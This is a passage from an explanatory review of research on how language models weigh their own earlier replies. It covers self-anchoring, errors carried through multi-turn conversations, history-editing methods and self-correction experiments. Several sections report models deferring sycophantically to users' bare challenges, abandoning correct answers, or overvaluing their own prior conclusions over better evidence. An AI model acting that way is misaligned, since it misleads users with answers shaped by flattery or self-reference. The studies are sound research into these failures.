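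If the result holds, the model favored its own answer over a more informative one. Another model's answer would have been a second opinion, while the model's own answer added nothing to what it could already compute. Under Christensen's principle of impartiality, people should not favor an opinion because it is their own.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) traces how a model identifies text as its own to an internal mark of who is speaking. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and the researchers found the patterns in those numbers that differ most between the model's own message and the same words from a user. When they removed these patterns from a model's own message, the models claimed it as theirs at most 7 percent of the time. When they added the patterns to a user's message, the models became more likely to claim it in all seven setups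 tested, though the size of the increase varied widely. A model may therefore treat a sentence as its own when a developer inserted it under the model's name.

### Why a model might treat its own words as evidence

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer acts as a proxy for the evidence behind it. People often reason this way. Someone who remembers choosing one apartment over another, but not why, can infer that the one they chose probably had some advantage. The researchers also cite an experiment in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting and then estimated its exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards their first judgment. One explanation is that the brain saves effort by committing to a choice instead of tracking how likely every alternative is.

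Another explanation is that language models learn by predicting text written by people, who often had information the models lacked. If an article states a city's latitude, a model that treats the number as correct will predict the rest of the article better. When the model later writes a latitude itself, it may treat that number as if it also came from an informed author.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes this as a delusion in which an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains it with a game in which one box contains a prize and another a frog. A model learns by watching an expert who has been told where the prize is and always opens the correct box. Then the model has to play without being told. It opens box A at random, and since every box it has seen opened contained the prize, it becomes certain that box A does too. The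 two ways of treating its choice are

p(prize in A | A was opened) = 1

p(prize in A | do(open A)) = 0.5

The "do" in the second line marks an intervention, an action the agent takes itself. The agent can learn from such an action only through its effects, for example when the box turns out to contain a frog. It must not infer from its choice what it must have known.

The same mistake could produce the overconfidence in the latitude experiment. Suppose a model gives 25.3 a probability of 0.6 and writes it down. If it then reads that number as the work of an author who is right 95 percent of the time, its confidence becomes

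0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.57 / 0.59 = 0.97

It should have stayed at 0.6. But this explanation doesn't fit the attribution experiment well, because it implies that an answer from another model should also have raised confidence. A variant fits better. Authors rarely contradict themselves from one line to the next, so a model that has learned this will predict that a speaker who said "b" will say "b" again, whether or not "b" is true. It would not make the same prediction about a different speaker.

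The variant also raises a question about how Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence, which they took from the probability of the next letter after "My final answer is:". Once the first answer is visible, that probability may partly reflect how well a letter fits the conversation. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found a similar problem in models that answer questions about images. As the models reasoned towards an answer, its probability increasingly reflected agreement with their own reasoning instead of the chance that it was correct. In one case, a model became steadily surer that a length was 3 inches when it was 2. Agreement between separate attempts remained a useful measure of uncertainty. This caveat applies only to the confidence scores, not to the finding that models in the latitude experiment changed their answers less often.

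*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides more direct evidence that training matters. Tsui put the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own reply and checked whether the model then reached the right answer. If a model recovers from 80 percent of the user's mistakes but only 28 percent of identical ones in its own reply, its "blind spot" is 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without special training in reasoning and was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

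Tsui then searched the training data for words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However". In ordinary collections of example conversations, the typical example contained none. The typical example contained 30 in one collection of text by reasoning models and 170 in another. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 percent, and adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89 percent. The models could evidently recognize many of these mistakes, but their training data contained few examples of self-correction.

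The blind spot may matter less for mistakes that models actually make. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4 to 11 percent of them, and may not have known enough to catch the rest. In the main comparison, the model also continues an unfinished reply when the mistake is its own, but starts a new reply when the mistake is the user's. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to the text's role in the conversation, including its position, rather than to authorship alone.

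If these habits come from training data, further training should be able to change them. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that a model can first learn by imitating others, and that a little more training on the information it will actually have when it acts can then remove the delusion.

None of this explains why opposing advice has too much influence. Kumaran and colleagues suspect the cause is training on human ratings, which may reward models for deferring to others. But if sycophancy were the only cause, Gemma would also have overvalued advice that agreed with its answer, and it hardly did. The researchers propose comparing models with and without this training, but didn't run that comparison.

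### Newer models

The models in the two-turn experiment date from 2024 and 2025 and are now well behind the best models. Later studies have tested related effects in newer models, mostly small open ones, with mixed results.

A model's earlier answers influence its later ones. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the facts of a problem over several turns and examined its final answer once it had all of them. When the model was still stuck with a wrong conclusion from an earlier reply, masking the conclusions in its earlier replies helped. The same model also favors its most recent answer. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* had it choose between its final answer and one from partway through its reasoning. On a set of long reasoning puzzles, it chose the final answer 97.7 percent of the time, and it never chose the earlier answer when only that one was right.

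Seeing an earlier answer can also make a model less likely to give the same answer again. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 open models with pairs of questions such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question and measured the effect on its answer to the second. In all but one model, the inserted answer shifted the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In 15 of the 22 models, a first "Yes" lowered that probability for more than half the pairs.

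Some of this effect makes sense, because something that is a sport is less likely to be mainly a hobby. But in one Qwen3 model, changing the instructions alone could reverse the effect. When the model was told to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, a first "Yes" made a second more likely in 12 percent of pairs. When it was told to be a helpful assistant, the figure was 81 percent. That reversal is hard to reconcile with a general drive for self-consistency.

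Armstrong cut the influence to at most 17 percent of its original size by suppressing one pattern in each model's internal activity. In two small Qwen3 models, however, even the gentler version of this edit reversed more than a third of answers to questions asked alone. The pattern seems to be partly a general leaning towards "Yes" or "No", so developers can't simply delete it.

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested stronger models by asking them to elaborate on their answers over five turns. The stated confidence of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost the same at the end as at the start, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by about 3 percentage points. None showed the large boost seen in Gemma 3. But the study used only 15 questions per model, and its follow-ups included asking what the model was least confident about, which could itself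 lower confidence. A model's stated confidence can also differ from the probability it gives its answer.

Models can overreact or underreact to evidence against their view. The models that Akke and colleagues tested overreacted to new laboratory results. *DERELAB* (2026) found the reverse with conclusions that an exception can overturn, such as "this bird can fly" when the bird turns out to be a penguin. GPT-5-mini recognized 95 percent of the time that a new fact weakened its conclusion, but correctly revised the conclusion only 20 percent of the time.

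The difference may lie in how much the model has to infer from the evidence. The adviser in the two-turn experiment stated a rival answer, so the model only had to adopt it. In *DERELAB*, the model had to work out that its conclusion no longer followed. Extended reasoning largely suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B, which would make sense if the model had trouble working out what the new fact implied.

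## Do models answer better with or without their earlier replies?

A developer who sends a conversation to a model can leave out the model's earlier replies. The next answer may depend on work in those replies. But models tend to favor an answer when the conversation shows that they gave it, so an early mistake may remain long after the user has supplied the facts that correct it.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

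Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that models usually solve and revealed them a piece at a time. One of the original questions asks how long Jay needs to get to 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the piecemeal version, the user first asks only how long it will take until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Before that last message, the natural answer is 3 hours. With 8 snowballs melting every hour, the right answer is 60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours.

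Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers scored every answer the tested model attempted and ended the conversation as soon as one was right, so a model could have several tries at a piecemeal task. As a control, they also listed all the pieces in a single message. They ran 600 tasks of six kinds on 15 models, ten times in each format. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, scored as follows:

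| Task | Original wording | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing Python code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calling software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Elementary math | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Describing a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarizing documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

(The first four rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last two give quality scores out of 100.)

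Performance fell by an average of 39 percent across all models and tasks when the task arrived over several turns. The average scores in the paper's introduction, 90 and 65, imply a smaller fall of 28 percent. Models kept 95.1 percent of their original performance when the pieces of the task came in one message, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers defined a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score on a task, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16 percent, but unreliability more than doubled, with about 50 points between a model's good and bad runs at the same task. Splitting a task into two pieces was enough to cause the inconsistency in the two models they tested for this. Making the models' word choice as predictable as the settings allow didn't remove it,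 because one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Newer models have improved, though unevenly. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found that the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent, with some models losing only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports an average loss of 36.3 percentage points across eight models, though in coding GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85 percent accuracy however the conversation went.

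### How much of the loss comes from the replies

When a task is spread over several messages instead of given in one, the facts are further apart, the user's intention is harder to make out, and the model's own premature answers lie in between. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the models' failure to work out what the user wants. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* provides some support for this. Models scored 6 to 8 points lower when a single message proposed a change to the task and then accepted or rejected it than when the message stated the final task directly. They had trouble telling which version applied even though they had not yet replied to anything.

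Some systems also fail before their earlier replies can do much harm. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied models that search for documents before answering. Some lost accuracy as soon as a question was split into a series of conversational clues. Others found the documents they needed but failed to use them across turns. At least one kept nearly all of its accuracy.

But Laban and Hayashi's data suggest that a model's earlier replies do a good deal of harm. In one experiment, the user ended the conversation by restating every piece of the task in a single message. This raised GPT-4o's average score on four kinds of task from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 90.9 it scored when it saw only the same list of pieces. Restating all the facts given so far at every turn raised the score only to 65.3.

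The researchers found that models often tried to solve the whole problem too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that attempt. In the snowball example, a model that has said "3 hours" may patch its old calculation instead of redoing it. By contrast, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when the user supplied it two sentences at a time as when they had the whole text, because they could translate each new sentence without revising the earlier ones. When a conversation has gone wrong, the researchers advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation.

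### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied answers that were wrong from the start, unlike early answers in a task given piece by piece, which may be reasonable at the time and turn out wrong later. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn the user named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth 12, the model should answer 52.

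Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. If a model had a constant chance p of getting each step right and never corrected an error, the number of steps it could complete without a mistake half the time would be about

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability of 0.99, its chance of making no errors falls to about half after 69 steps. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fell below half within 15 turns, and its accuracy was dropping as the task went on.

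To find out why, the researchers edited the model's earlier totals so that all of them were correct or a chosen share were wrong, then checked its answer on turn 100. They counted that answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying an old error forward didn't count as a new error.

When the history was fully correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100, while the smaller models were somewhat less accurate than at the start. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals in the history rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and their explanation is that a model trained to predict text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. This fits the suggestion that models have learned to predict that speakers will go on as they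 began.

Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong totals as after a correct history. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers, so their new answers were close to fresh ones. For models without this training, showing only the most recent turns helped because it left fewer errors in the context. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn worked less well. Gemma 3 improved early on but then ran out of context, and the Qwen3 thinking models made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

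Reasoning helped here but not with piecemeal tasks, where o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got lost as badly as the other models. A model can work out the running total at every turn from the user's messages alone, so thinking it through again gives the right answer. In a piecemeal task, the early turns lack the necessary facts. The two reasoning models wrote replies a third longer than the others', and Laban and Hayashi found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

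Real agents seem to have similar trouble. Sinha and colleagues searched descriptions of failed runs on three tests of AI agents for cases where an agent repeated or built on its own mistakes. They estimate that such cases make up about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a set of questions that require research with tools, 33 percent on a simulated shopping site and 48 percent in a simulated household. They judged this by reading transcripts, without a controlled comparison.

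### Everyday conversations without the replies

Most people don't reveal a math problem one clue at a time, and their conversations drift between topics. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations from two public collections of chat logs and had four models, including GPT-5.2, write the next reply from different amounts of the history. GPT-5 then compared each reply with the one the same model wrote from the full history.

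| What the model saw besides the current message | Reply compared with full history |
| --- | --- |
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
| Only the last message and reply | Often about as good |
| The user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Modestly lower quality, about as relevant |
| Nothing | Much worse |

The summaries probably worked well because models with a full history tended to rehash what they had already written. With summaries, their replies were about 25 percent shorter and dealt more directly with the current message. The reduced versions also used roughly an eighth as much context.

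The verdicts depend on GPT-5's judgment, though it agreed with human raters at least 90 percent of the time. In the main experiment, other models had written the earlier replies, which came from the logs. When Huang and colleagues let each model build up a history of its own replies, leaving them out often worked about as well as keeping them.

Earlier replies matter so little partly because many messages don't depend on them. Huang and colleagues classed 36.4 percent of users' messages as answerable without any of the earlier conversation. Many others refer back only to something the user said, such as a passage pasted in at the start. But if a model has listed some references and the user writes "The second one is not working," the model can't respond sensibly unless it can see the list.

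Huang and colleagues also trained a small program to decide, message by message, whether to include the replies. It estimates the probability that the full history will give a better answer and subtracts a penalty for length:

score = P(full history is better) − λ × (length of earlier replies / average length)

The developer chooses the weight λ and a threshold, and the program includes the earlier replies when the score reaches the threshold. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.2. If a message has a probability of 0.5 and the earlier replies are twice the average length, it scores 0.3 and the program includes them. If they are four times the average length, it scores 0.1 and the program leaves them out. With GPT-5.2, the program saved only 13 percent of the token cost while keeping over 99 percent of full-history performance. It also worked on the other models without retraining, which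 suggests that whether a reply is needed depends more on the conversation than on the model.

### Context pollution

Errors or stale assumptions in a model's earlier replies can spread into its later ones, a problem known as context pollution. In one conversation that Huang and colleagues describe, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a map, and later asked to switch to another such method, t-SNE. The model kept a setting it had chosen for UMAP, which introduced a bug. Without its earlier reply, it wrote correct code.

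To see how common this is, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies by GPT-5.2 from 150 conversations. It flagged 104 of the replies, or 14.3 percent, and they were spread over 59 conversations. Nearly all were of three kinds:

- the model followed an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction (39 cases)
- it reused code that was wrong or no longer wanted (30 cases)
- it repeated a false statement from an earlier reply (27 cases)

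A long context can make models less accurate whatever it contains, so the researchers took these 96 cases and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and Claude Haiku flagged none of the new replies. (In one of them GPT-5.2 apologized for the filler, as if it had written it.)

This rules out length as the direct cause of the carried-over content, but the result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't repeat a false statement about a novel if the statement has been removed from the history. Some of the flagged cases would also have disappeared by chance on a second try with the same history. The piecemeal math problems, which have known solutions, provide better evidence that removing the replies improves answers. Leaving out the earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy on these problems. In one of the recovered cases,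 the model with the full history had concluded that a solvable problem was impossible, because a flawed argument from an early reply had persisted for several turns.

Newer models differ in how well they handle changing facts. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, includes a case in which the user revises a price several times. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose earlier replies still contained the old figures, gave a price the user had already replaced. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tracked such changes more reliably.

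### The same evidence by any route

*Same Evidence, Different Answers* turns the problem into a requirement. Once a user has supplied all the facts, the model should answer as it would have done if they had come in one complete message:

P(answer | piecemeal conversation) ≈ P(answer | complete question)

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to meet this requirement, using itself as the teacher. The training works as follows.

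1. They split a math problem into pieces and let the model reply as each piece arrives. They keep the whole conversation, including any premature answers, up to the user's last message.
2. They make two copies of the model. The student will change during training, and the teacher will not.
3. The student reads the conversation and writes a final answer.
4. The teacher reads only the complete problem. At each point in the student's answer, it calculates how likely each possible next token would be.
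5. They adjust the student so that its own probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

The measure of distance in the last step is the average, over all the tokens in the answer, of

Σ p_student × ln(p_student / p_teacher)

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose the student is about to write how many hours Jay needs and gives 3 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The distance is 0.7 × ln 7 + 0.3 × ln(1/3), or about 1.03. If training brings the student to 0.2 and 0.8, the distance drops to 0.04. The researchers applied this only to final answers. At earlier turns, the teacher would have been using facts that the student couldn't yet know.

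After training on 6,000 such conversations, the model solved 82.5 percent of piecemeal math problems, up from 65.9 percent. Its accuracy on complete questions stayed at 90.2 percent. It also improved on five kinds of task it was not trained on, from an average of 36.9 to 49.8. Ordinary training on correct final answers to the same conversations produced no gain in piecemeal math, so the improvement seems to depend on the comparison with the complete question.

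The paper compares this with several ways of helping the untrained model:

| Condition | Accuracy on math problems |
| --- | --- |
| Piecemeal, no help | 65.9% |
| Model first checks whether it has all the facts | 67.0% |
| Model first restates the current goal | 72.8% |
| A second copy rewrites the conversation as one request | 79.6% |
| Neutral acknowledgments replace the earlier replies | 80.6% |
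| All pieces in one message | 87.4% |

Replacing the model's replies with neutral acknowledgments gives the clearest estimate of how much harm the replies do. The acknowledgments were phrases like "Message received," repeated to match the length of the original replies, and nothing else in the conversation changed. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points, about two thirds of the 21.5-point gap between giving the model a problem in pieces over several turns and giving it the same pieces in one message. Most of this model's loss therefore came from the content of its own replies, and the rest presumably came from having the facts spread over several turns.

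Prompting the model to restate the goal before every reply, which amounts to telling it to reset, recovered less than half as much. When the researchers used that prompt on the trained model, its accuracy fell from 82.5 to 79.6 percent. They suggest that a mistaken restatement gives the model one more piece of its own text to rely on.

They also planted mistakes by following a complete math problem with a message in the model's name. The message said that the model had solved the problem and checked the result, but it gave a wrong answer, usually off by one. The untrained model's accuracy dropped from 90.2 to 33.0 percent, while the trained model's dropped only to 89.3 percent. When the same wrong number appeared in the user's message as a "verified" hint, the untrained model scored 63.1 percent and the trained one 88.3 percent.

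A model could get these results by ignoring everything it had said before, which would be a serious defect in long tasks. To test for this, the researchers had the user ask the model, partway through a conversation, to make up a random number and remember it. At the end, the user asked for the sum of that number and the answer to the math problem. The number appeared only in the model's own reply, and the trained model got 82.5 percent of the answers right, so it could use an earlier reply when the task required it. Recalling a number is easier than deciding how far to trust an earlier conclusion that might be useful or wrong.

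The experiments used small models with their reasoning mode turned off. Since the teacher is the same model, the training can't fix answers that the model gets wrong even with the complete question. A similar method has worked on a wider range of models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) also trained models to match their own single-message behavior and reached 92 to 100 percent of single-message performance in models from four families.

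### Route independence and the time-slice view

The requirement that the same facts should lead to the same answer resembles the time-slice view, on which what an agent should believe depends only on its present state and evidence. An agent that updates by conditionalization can also accept the requirement, because the order in which evidence arrives makes no difference as long as none is lost. If it conditionalized on each fact about the snowballs, it would end up confident that the answer is 5 hours, whatever order it learned them in. The requirement conflicts only with the idea that an earlier conclusion deserves weight just because the agent reached it.

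A model's earlier replies are also part of its present evidence, but in the math experiments they add no facts to the user's messages, because the model derived them from those messages. Deleting a reply that contains a random number or the result of a test the model ran does remove evidence. The two contexts then no longer contain the same facts, so the requirement doesn't apply.

The requirement also has a drawback when more than one answer is reasonable. Suppose the purchasing agent, given all the facts at once, would estimate the chance of an on-time delivery at 0.6 half the time and at 0.7 the other half. To meet the requirement, it would have to remain equally likely to give either figure even after telling a user 0.6, which would bring back the costly switching between the two. Math problems with a single right answer don't reveal this drawback.

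### Editing the history

Deleting every reply is safe only if the user's messages contain everything needed for the next answer. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), three models acted as customer service agents for a phone company and used software tools to diagnose faults. The tool results appeared only on the agent's side of the conversation, so without that side, an agent repeated the same lookups until it ran out of steps.

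| Model | Full history | Agent's side removed | History rebuilt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2% | 0% | 57.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78.9% | 0% | 71.9% |

The last column is the method that the paper proposes. A separate model, the reviewer, reads only the user's messages and writes down what the task is. It then compares this description with the assistant's replies and notes what they got right and wrong. If it finds a serious problem, it replaces the conversation with the task description and the work it judged correct. In the customer service test this avoided the collapse to zero, but it didn't improve on leaving the history alone. (The differences between those two columns could be due to chance.)

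Rebuilding the history worked much better on piecemeal tasks, where the user's messages do contain everything the model needs. On 107 database questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1 percent with the full history, 69.2 percent with its replies removed and 75.7 percent with the history rebuilt. The math results are harder to interpret, because in almost half the cases the reviewer had solved the problem itself and written the answer into its notes. In the other cases, rebuilding brought no gain.

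The reviewer also helped only when it worked out the task without seeing the assistant's replies. When it could see them, accuracy on a set of difficult coding problems fell from 53 to 11 percent, below the 16 percent the assistant managed with no reviewer. Accuracy in math fell from 80 to 40 percent, compared with 60 percent with no reviewer. Telling the reviewer to rely only on what the user had said did not solve the problem. These results come from single runs on small sets of problems, but the drops are large. An agent checking its own long history should probably restate the task from the user's messages before it looks at its earlier work.

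Summaries did badly in this test, although they had done well in everyday conversations. A model that condensed the history faithfully at every turn scored 53.3 percent on the database questions, slightly less than with no summary, and a version with two rounds of condensing scored 47.7 percent. The researchers examined 340 summaries and found no mention of an error by the assistant in any of them, so the errors were carried forward uncorrected. A one-sentence summary of an ordinary chat mostly removes clutter, but in a piecemeal task it may preserve a wrong answer.

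Automatic condensing can also start too late. *MT-OSC*, by Singh, Tu and colleagues, proposes a system that condenses the chat history in the background during a conversation. When the researchers behind the reviewer rebuilt that system from its published description, it altered only 6 of the 107 database conversations, because most ended before it started condensing. It may be better suited to long conversations.

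Ideally, a system would delete only the harmful parts of a reply. To find them, *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* took 111 passages from assistants' replies and had the model answer many times with and without each one. Removing a passage made almost no difference on average, but 16 passages raised or lowered accuracy by at least 25 percentage points, when chance alone would produce about 9. The damage therefore seems to come from a few passages, and the reviewer could not distinguish them from the rest. In a subset of 66 passages, it removed all 7 harmful ones but kept only 5 of the others.

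Another approach is to let the user edit the conversation. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) describes a chat program with a mode users can switch on, in which a request such as "change my question about GDP to 2022" makes a model rewrite the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. Seventeen people, most of them technology professionals, tried three tasks with this program and with an ordinary chat program.

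They found the edited conversations clearer and were less inclined to start over. In three sample conversations from the ordinary chat, an average of 71.4 percent of the text was obsolete by the end, and editing cut the average length from 581 tokens to 238.

Barry and Hines measured what people thought of the conversations, not whether the model's later answers were more accurate. They acknowledge that an editable history creates security risks and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for what a model did. After an edit, the transcript shows the model giving answers about 2022 that it never gave at the time.

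## Does a model improve its answer when asked to reconsider?

After a model blames a bug on the cache, it may receive a message prompting it to reconsider. The message may be a request to recheck with no new information, a challenge such as "Are you sure?" that gives no reason for doubt, or new evidence, such as a test result or an argument for another answer. A rational agent would respond differently to each.

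### What a rational agent would do

A request to recheck isn't evidence of where an error is, so it shouldn't by itself change a model's confidence in its answer. An ideal Bayesian agent would gain nothing from rechecking, but a real model may catch a mistake it made the first time. If its two answers differ, it should weigh them by their reliability.

A bare challenge is weak evidence of a mistake if people challenge wrong answers more often than right ones. By Bayes' rule,

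odds of being right after the challenge = odds before × p(challenge | right) / p(challenge | wrong)

The fraction at the end is called a likelihood ratio. Suppose users challenge 10 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones (invented rates), so the ratio is 1/3. A model that is 80 percent confident has odds of 4 to 1, and the challenge should lower them to 4 to 3, or 57 percent. A confidence of 95 percent should fall to 86 percent, and 60 percent should fall to 33 percent.

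Even if the original answer has only a 33 percent chance of being right, the model may have no reason to switch. If the question has four options and the other three are equally likely, each has a 22 percent chance, so the original answer is still the best guess. A bare challenge is often a good reason to recheck or admit doubt, but rarely to adopt a particular new answer.

In most experiments, the researchers challenge every answer, so a challenge is no evidence that the answer is wrong. The model can't detect this, and it might reasonably respond as it would to an ordinary user, whose challenge could be evidence of a mistake. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that not every shift towards a user's opinion is sycophancy, meaning excessive deference to the user. To separate sycophantic shifts from reasonable ones, it compares how far a model shifts when an opinion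 is attributed to the user and when it is attributed to an unnamed third party.

New evidence can justify a much larger change. Suppose the agent is 80 percent confident that the cache is at fault, and a test shows that the bug persists with the cache switched off. If that result has a probability of 0.05 when the cache is at fault and 0.95 when it isn't, the agent's confidence should fall to 17 percent. A counterargument is harder to assess, because people can construct plausible arguments for false conclusions. The agent should check the argument's steps and change its confidence only as far as they hold up.

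### Rechecking without feedback

By 2023 several studies had reported that language models could find and fix their own mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this by having models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. They gave the models no outside feedback. The percentages of correct answers were:

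| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Some of the earlier studies found gains because the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when to stop asking for revisions. The model therefore revised only its wrong answers. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent. Even picking at random from the remaining options would produce part of such a gain, because it would correct some of the wrong answers.

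Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did so badly on the common-sense questions because the wrong options looked relevant and the request for a review made the model more likely to switch to another option. If so, the request worked like a challenge, even though nobody had disputed the answer.

The researchers also found that some reported gains came from unfair comparisons. In one writing task, the review instructions included information that the original prompt lacked. When the researchers added that information to the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. They also tested debates in which copies of a model criticized one another's answers. On school mathematics, a debate that used nine responses scored 83.0 percent, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2 percent.

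Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the exercise with five newer models and got better results. They also counted changes in each direction. One test used logic puzzles in which the model must make each variable true or false so that a long formula holds. These puzzles are hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. The other two tests in the table use multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The changes are percentages of all questions.

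| Model and test | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 17.9 | 0.0 | +17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 12.8 | 13.3 | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 | 8.5 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, logic puzzles | 14.5 | 0.4 | +14.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 7.0 | 3.3 | +3.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 15.0 | 8.5 | +6.5 |
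| Gemini Pro, logic puzzles | 3.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Gemini Pro, BBEH | 4.0 | 2.9 | +1.1 |
| Gemini Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 10.6 | 9.3 | +1.2 |

Haiku's score on BBEH changed by only half a point when it reconsidered, but many of its individual answers changed. At first, 35 percent of its answers were right. It gave up 38 percent of those right answers and fixed 20 percent of its wrong ones. It did slightly better overall on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 11 percent of its first answers there were right, so it had few right answers to lose, and even careless switching can raise a score that low.

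On the logic puzzles, models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, because they could test each solution against the formula. Across the BBEH tasks, gains also tended to be larger where answers were easier to check. Where there was no clear standard, models could revise by default. In Codenames, a game of one-word clues, Haiku replaced its clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues did not compare rechecking with a vote over fresh answers, so the gains don't show that rechecking is the best use of the extra work.

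### What reasoning models changed

The reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models often rewards a correct final answer. This can strengthen a model's habit of checking its work, because correcting a mistake in its reasoning can lead it to the rewarded answer. Tsui's finding that reasoning models often write words like "Wait" fits this explanation. In June 2025, however, *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* still described self-correction as a promising but isolated occurrence, despite progress from reinforcement learning.

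A model that has already rechecked its work before replying has fewer errors left to fix when asked to reconsider. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that added self-correction methods improved reasoning models only a little and took a lot of time. Gemini Pro's small gains in the table fit this pattern, although it had little room to improve on the logic puzzles, where only 3 percent of its initial answers were wrong.

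The errors that remain may also be harder to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper attributes this to weak models making many shallow slips, while a strong model's remaining errors come from deeper misunderstandings. A second attempt is likely to repeat a misunderstanding, just as separate runs of one model often give the same wrong answer.

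### Bare challenges

Early chatbots often changed their answers when challenged, even without being given a reason. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which ten models, when asked "are you sure?", changed their answers an average of 46 percent of the time across seven tasks. Researchers usually treated such reversals as a fault, and many counted only the cases in which a model abandoned a correct answer.

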